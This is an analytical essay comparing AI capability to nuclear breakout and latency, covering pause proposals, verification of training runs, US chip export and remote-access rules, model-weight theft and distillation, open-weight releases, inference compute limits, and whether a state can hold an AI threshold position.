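If Iran had rushed to produce bomb material in 2022 and inspectors had discovered it only on the last day, governments would still have had most of the year that American officials estimated weaponization would take. Even the shorter American estimate from before the June 2025 strikes would have left them many weeks.

The equivalent moment for AI is when a state obtains a suitable model. According to the table, an unprepared state would then need up to four months to finish the remaining stages for cyber, if it has data centres and completes the stages one at a time, and one to eight months for planning. A state that had already prepared might need only days for either. A rival that detected the acquisition could therefore have months of warning, or almost none if the state had prepared.

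The developer of an open-weight model announces its release, so everyone knows when states gain access to it. Inspectors in Iran never had such a clear signal. But every state gains access on the same day, so the release doesn't show which of them intends to attack. A government can also privately ask a domestic developer for a less restricted version, and its rivals may not find out until it uses the model.

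### A pause measured in years of breakout time

So far, breakout has meant turning an existing model to military use. In debates about pausing AI development, the word also means moving from a permitted level of capability to a dangerous one. That requires building a better model, so it resembles Iran's enrichment of uranium more than its work on a bomb. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a state could be days from using an existing model militarily and still years from building a dangerous new one.

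A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would define a pause by breakout time in this other sense, modeled on the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. It would require the permitted models to be limited enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need a bare minimum of two to three years to get from them to gravely dangerous ones. Most other plans for a pause would freeze capabilities at some level or cap the size of training runs, rather than start from a breakout time.

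"Gravely dangerous" covers models that could improve themselves without human help, and models that could enable biological attacks, for example with new deadly viruses. The biological criterion is hard to apply. Anthropic judged that month that Mythos 5.1 met CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. If help with known weapons counts, breakout time is already zero for anyone with an unrestricted copy of that model.

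The proposal calls for a wide margin because models speed up the building of their successors. On this view, getting from 60 to 80 percent of the way to a dangerous model takes longer than getting from 80 to 100 percent, because researchers have better AI to help them by then. A permitted level that looks safely short of the danger may therefore be close to it in time. The speed-up also makes forecasts unreliable. A pause meant to leave three years of breakout time might leave only one, which would still give governments time to react, but a pause meant to leave one year might leave only four months.

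The proposal contrasts this with uranium, where half the material for a bomb doesn't help a state produce the other half. That is true of quantity, but most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade comes early, which is why Iran could be a week or two from bomb material once it had a large stock at 60 percent. The Iranian agreement dealt with this by limiting the enrichment level, the stockpile and the centrifuges together. The AI proposal would similarly allow a stronger model if the parties accepted tighter limits on chips.

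It may already be too late to get the full margin of 24 to 36 months without destroying existing models. The proposal's author thinks that, at the current pace, the frontier is one to two years from full self-improvement, and suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and of Mythos and Fable 5.1. Nobody can recall open-weight models, which the author puts 6 to 8 months behind. By those estimates, even if every developer deleted its closed models, the starting point would be 18 to 32 months from full self-improvement. Limits on chips would have to add the remaining months, and they could, because a secret project would have far less computing power than today's whole industry. But the result depends heavily on the one-to-two-year estimate, which is the author's own belief.

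A two-year margin at the start of a pause may also shrink before the end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two rival countries, which assumes that computing power keeps growing while the frontier is frozen. A country that cheats late in the pause therefore has more computers than one that cheats early, so it advances faster and the other side has less time to respond. In the paper's worked example, cooperation can last for 18.9 months. If both sides do matched safety research and can verify it, this rises to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring brings it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible. The September proposal tries to allow for it by letting its supervisors lower the permitted level later.

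### Finding out too late

Suppose two countries agree to such limits and one secretly trains a forbidden model. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a milder agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. He argues that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it discovers a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied.

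If inspectors find a secret stock of enriched uranium, governments can demand its surrender, guard it or bomb the building before the owner makes a weapon. But the weights of a finished model are files that the owner can quickly copy to many places, and governments could not then confirm, by strike or inspection, that every copy was gone. If converting the model to military use takes only days, a rival learns of the threat at about the time it becomes real.

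Daley therefore wants evidence during training. Chips would produce records that their owner can't secretly alter, and one side could quickly challenge a suspicious training run. Both sides would agree beforehand on the consequences, which could begin with extra inspections or the loss of market access.

Speed matters because governments use up warning time while they argue about evidence, and Daley expects long arguments. Records that show whether a run stayed within the limit can also show how many chips a country has, how often they fail and which sites do military work. A state that fears such spying will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

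Something similar happened in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, partly because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. In Daley's account, each figure was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, not the result of a technical calculation.

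Daley's scheme also works only if both sides want it. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival notice, and Daley says that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

### Training as an early alarm

A short weaponization step would move the warning to an earlier stage without removing it. Training a frontier model often takes months, and Daley himself calls a large run a reasonably visible industrial event, one that can leave evidence before the model is finished. A state without a suitable data centre has to build one first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch's finding that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, while the fastest completed frontier centre took about four. Construction and training together could give a rival half a year of warning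 or more. Nuclear controls already focus largely on an earlier stage, the production of material.

Detecting a large training run gives much better warning of a forbidden advance in capability than of the conversion of an existing model to military use. If an agreement forbids or limits large runs, a secret one is strong evidence of cheating. Without an agreement, companies routinely train large models for commercial reasons, so a rival that watches them learns roughly when new capabilities will arrive but not who will use them militarily. Watching training also gives no warning about states that download the finished models.

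Better algorithms weaken the alarm because they let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to a quarter of the computing power that a dangerous model needs today. If better methods halve the requirement every year, a run within the limit could produce the dangerous model after two years. If they cut it to a third every year, this would take about 15 months. These rates are illustrative, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect. Inspectors who check only the size of runs would see nothing wrong.

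The parties could keep lowering the limit or try to slow the improvements themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the second approach, with restrictions on research that contributes to frontier AI. These restrictions would be harder to police than a ban on large training runs, because much algorithmic research needs only a few people and a modest number of chips. Warning of violations would therefore depend more on informers and spies than on satellites.

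Inference compute is a different problem because a state can use it to get more out of an existing model without training anything. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured the length of cyber task, in a human expert's working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let the model use five times as many tokens. Since 2024, it has doubled about every 5.7 months for the best models, so the extra tokens were worth roughly ten months of progress. In the same study, open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, a state with large data centres could close the whole gap by using more tokens on each task, and its cyber breakout time in the table would fall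 from months to weeks.

Extra inference probably won't reliably make up for a weaker model. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled despite a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan, but that budget wasn't enough to overcome the problem. Extra inference seems to help a model that can already make progress on a task and may do little for one that is stuck.

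Where it does help, a rival can detect almost nothing. A data centre that runs a model for a cyber force looks much like one that runs it for paying customers. A limit on training would not cover this gain at all. This is one reason Daley treats training compute as a useful indicator for the near future but expects it to become less useful.

Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that both this and better algorithms could make verification much harder, and that monitoring tools take a long time to test and install. If a breakout takes only a few months, governments can't wait until a crisis begins to build these tools.

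## Where controls can act if the last step is missing

Governments can try to stop a nuclear programme while it is producing the material or while it is building the weapon, and each stage has its own controls. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors count it, seal it and monitor it with cameras. The agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, and of uranium enriched only enough for a power station within a year. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their rules, generally sell nuclear technology only to buyers that accept inspections of all their nuclear material.

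Controls on building the weapon are rarer. The best-known are in Section T of the 2015 Iran agreement, in which Iran promised not to simulate nuclear explosive devices on a computer or develop neutron sources driven by explosives. Iran also needed permission from a commission of the agreement's members to use detonation systems that fire at many points at once, or the very fast cameras that record such explosions, and could use them only for non-nuclear purposes. Elsewhere in the agreement, Iran agreed not to cast or machine uranium metal for 15 years.

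Section T was hard to check. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, pointed out that, unlike other parts of the agreement, it contained no promise of declarations or access. Russia disputed that the agency had any role in enforcing it. But even a ban that inspectors can't fully verify has some value, because a leaked document about an explosive neutron source would be evidence of a violation.

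### What an early control costs

Distinguishing weapons work from civilian work also lets governments share civilian technology more freely. Dalton and colleagues suggest that a country could receive more cooperation if its nuclear programme looks like other peaceful ones and shows no sign of weapons work. Suppliers that can't rely on this distinction have to restrict the civilian technology itself. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and stayed outside the treaty, and it had trouble buying foreign reactors and fuel for its power stations until the suppliers made an exception for it in 2008.

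When a military use of AI needs little work beyond the civilian model, governments can control only the earlier stages. The chips that train a model to sort intercepted messages can also train one to find tumours, so a limit on chips affects hospitals and shops as well as armies. Those affected will press for exceptions, as they did successfully with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments.

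A chokepoint for AI is most useful if few actors control it, outsiders can see when someone gets past it, and the controller can take back what it has let through. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Chokepoint | Concentration | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Very high | High | Partial, because machines need the maker's parts |
| Advanced chips | High | Low after sale | Low |
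| Large training clusters | Medium | High for the building, low for its purpose | Only until someone copies the model |
| Weights of closed models | High | Low, since theft may leave no trace | None |
| Decision to publish weights | Medium | High, but often only on the day | None |
| Inference compute | Medium | Low | High if rented, low if bought |

### Machines, chips and data centres

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Each is about the size of a bus, and ASML ships only a few dozen a year, so it knows where they go. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. A customer that already owns a machine still depends on ASML for spare parts and engineers, which gives governments some power after the sale.

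Chipmaking equipment is the strongest chokepoint in the table, but it is the furthest from any military use, so controls on it work slowly. China can make less efficient chips with older machines, and it is trying to replace the machines it can't buy. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips. Some of the people involved thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips.

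The supply of advanced chips is nearly as concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The United States can restrict their sale because it applies its export law to foreign products made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, has expanded them repeatedly since October 2022. In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on chipmaking equipment. But chips are small and valuable, and once they leave the factory, they are much harder to track than lithography machines.

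Large training clusters are easier to find, but their purpose is no clearer from outside, and they are hard to stop without their owners' consent. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), judges that crippling America's AI industry with physical attacks would take far more than a few small strikes. An attack on that scale could start a war, and it would not destroy finished models that their owners had already copied elsewhere.

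### What China may buy

The United States has loosened some of its controls on chips for China and tightened others. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip from the generation before its best, with a 25 percent fee for the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials previously presumed they would refuse a licence for such a chip, but they now decide case by case if it falls below limits on processing speed and on how fast it can read its memory. They still presume refusal for chips above either limit.

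The seller may export the chips only if the sale does not make American customers wait longer, China receives at most half as many units of the product as customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has tested samples. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, so the control depends partly on that company.

Screening buyers is difficult too. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, the New York Times visited the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. Corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions. Inspectors who can't find a buyer's office would struggle to check what its chips are running, though this case doesn't prove that an army would have received them.

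The scale of the approvals became public on 19 November 2026, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the release of licensing data in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together accounted for 272,000 of them, or 31 percent. The Pentagon lists all four among companies it alleges have links to the Chinese military.

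Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. China restricts the trade as well. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first deliveries had needed Chinese import permits and that domestic chips were gaining ground. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals are therefore better evidence of what Washington is willing to sell than of how much computing power China has gained.

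The tightening concerns rented chips. A Chinese company that can't buy the best chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American officials had previously advised that export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider wasn't sending the customer any goods, software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November.

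Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading chips over several sites. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because officials think companies there might pass chips on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if their suppliers report the sales.

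The rule exempts one civilian use, computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. To use the exemption, the supplier or operator has to file information with the government. The exemption avoids some of the burden that a control on chips places on civilians, but only if somebody can check that the chips are used only for recommender systems.

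The new control may change again, since companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call some of the rule's claims about earlier data-centre deals contestable. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will judge data-centre applications case by case but have not explained what factors they will consider.

### Stealing the weights

A country that steals a centrifuge design still has to build and run the centrifuges. If it steals a model's weights, it has nearly everything that the developer's months of computing produced, and it needs only suitable chips and ordinary software to run the model. It doesn't get the data or the staff needed to produce the next model, so its copy becomes outdated within months unless it steals a newer model.

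*Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security. Each level describes the strongest kind of attack that the defences should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
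| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state services on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The upper levels matter most for military use and are the hardest to reach. Nevo and colleagues thought that stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most attackers, but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated state programmes. Both companies and attackers have had time to improve since then. The table assumes that a stronger operation needs more experts, but a model that can break into a hardened network in an afternoon makes that assumption less reliable.

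The large size of a model's weights helps defenders. If the weights take up a terabyte, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second. If the data centre let only 10 gigabytes out each day, copying them would take 100 days, and somebody might notice. Such a limit wouldn't slow most customers, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. But it wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, which can hold a terabyte.

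American law does little to control weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The November rule removed that requirement and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Officials had never enforced the requirement, so removing it changed little in practice, and it would not have prevented theft.

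### Learning from a rival's answers

A competitor can acquire part of a model's ability without stealing anything from the developer's computers. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, a method called distillation. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but most forbid competitors to distill their models.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was distilling American models and evading restrictions meant to prevent it. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In an April memo, the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American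 models on an industrial scale.

The Chinese government rejected the White House accusation. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, where it said it had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's answers, although its web data contained pages that OpenAI's models had written. Other critics called Anthropic hypocritical, since it had trained its models on books without permission and had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The researcher Nathan Lambert questioned how much distillation could explain, and thought 150,000 exchanges would make little difference to a model of DeepSeek's size.

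Outsiders can't check the account data, and Anthropic has an interest in tighter controls on its Chinese rivals. But a control on weights has a problem however much distillation contributes. If distillation works as well as the accusers fear, a developer gives away part of its model's ability with every answer it sells. If it contributes little, Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier mostly through their own work.

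Distillation is still weaker than theft. The copier needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it, and can learn only from the answers to its own questions. A developer can also close suspicious accounts, and it can withhold its best model from the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for some cyber uses. Anthropic argued that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, which is one reason it wants chip controls to continue.

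### Publishing the weights

The decision to publish a model's weights looks like a good place for a control. Few organisations can train a model near the frontier, and each has to choose whether to publish the weights. A government could require tests before publication, or forbid it.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its published model can release a safer version, but users don't have to install it. A nuclear exporter, by contrast, keeps some leverage after selling a reactor because the buyer usually needs more fuel.

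A ban would also have to cover every country with a capable developer. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would mainly remove American models from those available. A ban would also seriously disrupt civilian work, because companies and universities use published models to keep their data on their own computers, and researchers use them to study how models work.

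### Computing power as a late chokepoint

People who obtain a model by theft, distillation or lawful download still need compute to run it. This makes inference compute the closest thing AI has to a chokepoint after the capability exists. Limiting access to that compute works against all three groups and doesn't require anyone to recover copies of the model.

How much computing power a state needs depends on how many copies of a model it wants to run at once. For illustration, assume a server with eight H200 chips can hold a large model and serve 50 agents at once. The true number of agents could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model and the task. The last column compares each use with the threshold of about 750 chips in the American rule on rented computing.

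| Use | Agents | Servers | Chips | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking 200 organisations, one agent each | 200 | 4 | 32 | About 4 percent |
| One agent for each of 100,000 military staff | 100,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 21 times |
| A million agents searching software for flaws | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 160,000 | 213 times |

On these assumptions, a shortage of chips would seriously hinder an army that wanted to use a model everywhere. It would also force a state to choose between military work and its own economy, since the same chips serve civilian customers. A state can therefore have an excellent model but gain much less from it than a rival with 20 times the computing power.

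Limits on inference compute can restrict mass use, but the same table shows why they can't be relied on to stop a small group of skilled attackers. Thirty-two chips would fit in one room, and the espionage campaign that used ARTEX was on about the scale of the first row. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra against AISI's hardest network cost $168, so a thousand such runs would cost about $168,000, which an intelligence service could easily afford. Even the threshold of 750 chips would allow more than 4,500 agents to run at once.

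Inference compute is also hard to take back. A government can refuse to sell more chips, but those already installed will run for years. On paper, the American rule addresses this by requiring the operator of a foreign data centre to obtain a new licence if it starts using existing chips to give covered companies more than the permitted amount of computing power. Operators already doing so had 90 days from 19 November to obtain one. A Malaysian company with American customers has good reason to comply, but an army that owns its chips has much less reason, and the United States could not easily find out that it had switched them from one model to another.

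Renting out chips leaves more control than selling them, because a data centre operator can cut off a customer in minutes, while a seller can't stop a buyer from using a chip. It therefore seems odd that, under the January policy, officials consider case by case whether a Chinese company can have H200s in China, but refuse by default when the same company wants them in most other countries, where a friendly government might be able to switch them off.

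*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2024) describes chips that would work only for a limited amount of computing before they needed a new licence. Anyone holding a stolen model would then need continuing permission to run it on those chips. But chips already in use would not be affected, and a capable state might learn to disable the lock. Few foreign governments would want their hospitals and banks to depend on chips that Washington could turn off, and the lock would probably also encourage customers to buy Chinese chips.

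### Making a boundary on purpose

If military and civilian AI have no natural boundary, governments might create one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier study placed AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, propose this in another chapter of the RAND collection. They want the leading states and companies to agree that AI in weapons must differ from civilian AI in ways that inspectors can check.

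Vaynman and Volpe reject the more familiar idea of an IAEA for AI, because inspections thorough enough to work could expose both commercial secrets and military weaknesses. They also expect AI to make weapons that are now easy to recognise harder to tell from civilian equipment. A warship without a crew doesn't need cabins, so it could look like an automated cargo ship until somebody fitted missile launchers to it.

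Proposed differences between military and civilian systems include a cryptographic watermark that identifies a system as military, special chips, and development on networks with no connection to civilian ones. The rules could also require military systems, but not civilian models, to record their reasoning in a form that people can audit. Members would inspect each other's systems and make the same standards a condition of selling military AI to anyone else.

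Vaynman and Volpe call this arrangement a cartel because a small group would set the rules and put outsiders at a disadvantage. They think one country could not do it alone, since AI development is widely spread and lacks the chokepoints of technologies that need specialised factories. They understate how much advanced AI depends on ASML and TSMC, although they are right that American chip controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from producing competitive models. A deal between only the United States and China would leave out other countries and the companies that make the models.

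States would join, on this account, because a rival can't be deterred by a capability it doesn't know about, and because governments that can count each other's systems keep the option of limiting them later. Companies would join for more commercial reasons. Some buyers pay extra for certified goods, such as wood approved by the Forest Stewardship Council, and armed forces could likewise buy only from suppliers that met the standard. Companies may also fear being excluded from a market. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside it might have cost them $600 million a year in sales. Governments can also do expensive work that companies can't, such as having customs officers check the origin of diamonds under the Kimberley Process.

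These examples explain why a company might accept a label, but none involves a customer as powerful as a defence ministry that doesn't want the label. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government may punish a supplier for insisting on limits. A company would probably follow the cartel's rules only as long as its own government did.

A watermark proves that a system is military, but a state could secretly leave it off, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian. Vaynman and Volpe argue that institutions make such cheating harder over time. Iran, for instance, had more trouble hiding nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. They concede that the arrangement can work only if cheating would bring just a small, brief advantage. No state could safely join if a rival's secret system could defeat it outright.

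Whether a marker lasts depends largely on how much a military would lose by removing it. Hardened silos distinguished the superpowers' missiles from space rockets, and abandoning the silos would have left the missiles more vulnerable. A watermark has no such military benefit, and engineers can simply leave it out. Separate networks are more promising because armed forces already want them for secrecy, although that secrecy would make armed forces reluctant to let a rival inspect the networks. Commanders may also want auditable reasoning for their own use.

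The proposal is also more useful for some weapons than for others. If inspectors opened a declared missile and found an unmarked guidance system, that would be clear evidence of a violation, much as an undeclared centrifuge would be. But if an intelligence officer loaded an ordinary open-weight model onto an office server, inspectors would have no weapon to open, and the model would carry no military marker because nobody built it for an army.

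## Whether a state can stop just short of military AI

Marking military systems would help rivals see which weapons a state has. A threshold state, which could build a weapon quickly but holds back, needs rivals to believe that it hasn't built one, which is harder to show. It also wants them to believe that it could, and it can lose the benefit if they doubt either claim. Some states have managed this at the nuclear threshold for decades, and the reasons they succeeded bear on whether any state could do it with AI.

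### What has made nuclear thresholds last

In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium, but no bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, uses the episode to introduce a strategy many states have tried. States using it may threaten to build a bomb, threaten to build one and use it in the same war, or leave rivals unsure whether they already have one.

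The strategy is weak because the punishment usually comes late. An attacker may win before the bomb is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and no state without nuclear weapons could build one that fast today. An attacker may also care less about punishment that comes years later and perhaps falls on another leader. Building a bomb is also expensive for the state that makes the threat, and the threat itself may provoke an attack.

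Fuhrmann argues that a threshold state has its best chance when it meets three conditions:

- **Material.** The state can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and its rivals know it. This shortens the delay. It also makes the threat more convincing than a speech would, because such plants are expensive and hard to master. Of the 18 countries that have pursued centrifuge enrichment, only seven succeeded.
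- **Reassurance.** Rivals believe that the state will stay unarmed if they leave it alone. If they expect it to build a bomb anyway, they gain nothing by holding back.
- **High stakes.** The dispute matters enough to make the threat believable. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody had reason to think that Japan would build a bomb over it.

In the nuclear case, states can reassure others by accepting inspections and by refraining from preparing a test site or doing explosives work that has no civilian use. The weaponization step is useful to states that don't take it because it gives them specific activities to refrain from.

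Japan is the lasting example of a state that has stopped just short of nuclear weapons. It has tons of separated plutonium, belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and opens its nuclear plants to inspectors. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could build at least a crude device within a year, and other estimates range from under six months to two years. Yet few foreign observers, if any, think Japan is working on one. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still counts Japan, Germany and the Netherlands as particularly well placed to gain from being able to build nuclear weapons without having done so.

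Japan's record is good evidence that a country can stay just short of building nuclear weapons for a long time, but it does little to show that this deters anyone. The United States has promised to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and nobody can tell how much of China's or North Korea's caution comes from that promise and how much from Japan's plutonium. The alliance also gives Japan less reason to build a bomb, so it may have done as much as the inspections to keep Japan from building one.

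### How the threshold failed Iran

Iran could make the material, and the stakes would be about as high as possible if its own territory were attacked. But it struggled to reassure others that it would not build a bomb. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA say that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, but Israel and some experts contend that it secretly kept important parts of the programme, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Iran's restraint was hard to verify, and it was on record that the country had accumulated about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

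The position may have protected Iran for a while. *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (Ford, 2024), a speech by a former American nonproliferation official, partly credits the position for President Biden's opposition to an Israeli strike on Iranian nuclear sites. Six months after the speech, Israel and the United States bombed those sites. They attacked Iran again in February 2026, partly to keep it from building a bomb.

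Fuhrmann's chapter, written before either attack on Iran, gives reasons why enrichment plants should discourage a preventive strike. A state that has them usually has many sites, can move some equipment and may have hidden more. Iran had at least five known sites, one of them about 300 feet below a mountain. These advantages partly protected its ability to build a bomb. Two months into the 2026 war, a former American intelligence analyst thought the uranium was probably too deep for American bombs to reach. But the same advantages did much less to protect the country itself, which was attacked twice.

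Tristan Volpe has argued that a state loses leverage once it can both make fissile material and weaponize it, because others then see a bomb as inevitable. That fits Iran but not Japan, which is also close to a bomb, largely because other governments believe different things about the two states. Ford similarly compares Iran with Germany, which takes part in a uranium enrichment consortium without causing much alarm.

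### A world of states that could rearm

Japan and Iran stopped short of the bomb while other states had it. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that every nuclear power move to a similar position by dismantling its warheads but keeping the ability to rebuild them. He argued that nobody would attack, because any aggressor would know that its victim could rearm and retaliate. He compared statesmen to chess players who have learned to end a game four moves before checkmate instead of two.

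His proposal would reduce the danger of accidental launches, since no weapons would be ready to launch. But it requires leaders to think several moves ahead in a crisis, and it assumes that all sides would rearm at about the same speed. The economist Thomas Schelling had doubted this since the 1960s. He returned to the problem in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), when a new disarmament movement was winning support in Washington.

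Schelling argues that the useful answer to whether a state "has" nuclear weapons is a schedule of how many it could produce by what date. He draws a comparison with Switzerland, which has hardly any standing army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. No treaty can reduce every number in that schedule to zero, he argues, because the knowledge remains and enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. In a crisis, every responsible government would therefore have to assume that the others were rearming.

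The first state to finish rearming could bomb its rivals' laboratories, or demand under nuclear threat that they admit inspectors and stop. Each government would know this and try to be first. Schelling expected hair-trigger plans for rearmament, regular drills and target lists of foreign nuclear facilities. "It would be a nervous world," he concluded, and he preferred the existing world, with smaller arsenals that could survive an attack.

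Nobody can test either view, since no such world has existed. Schelling's case is stronger because it depends only on ordinary fear, while Schell's depends on foresight. But the race Schelling describes requires a gap long enough for one side to cross first, and a first weapon powerful enough to stop the others from crossing. AI may differ from nuclear weapons in both respects.

### The argument against a stable AI threshold

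The case that no state can hold a threshold position with AI has four steps:

1. A threshold state must refrain from something that its rivals can see.
2. If a civilian model needs no weaponization step, there is little to refrain from.
3. Rivals must therefore treat a state that has the capability as if it had the weapon.
4. A promise of restraint then gives them very little information.

Japan's example suggests that the demand for visible restraint is too strict. Inspectors can check that Japanese plutonium is still in its stores, but they can't search every workshop for explosives research, so other governments also rely on what they know about Japan's politics and alliances. The demand is reasonable between governments that distrust each other, such as those of the United States and China. As far as American intelligence could tell, Iran refrained from building a warhead, but its enemies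 didn't believe the restraint would last.

How much a state can refrain from depends on the use. Once it has a model and somewhere to run it, it needs hardly any further conversion for espionage or staff work. It could refrain from arming drones, or from spending months mapping a rival's power grid and rehearsing an attack on it. But the rival couldn't tell whether the state had refrained from preparing the grid attack or just hadn't been caught. Restraint with drones is easier to check because arming them involves fitting and testing munitions.

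The argument is weakest where it infers possession from capability. Schelling's schedule works for AI too, with a separate entry for each use and scale. A state might need a few days before its spies could use a new model, several months before it could disable a particular air-defence network, and thousands more chips before it could equip a whole army. Treating capability as possession is justified only for the shortest entries, which mostly concern spying. Governments already assume that their rivals spy with whatever tools they have. They need not assume the worst about the longer entries, and would often be wrong to do so.

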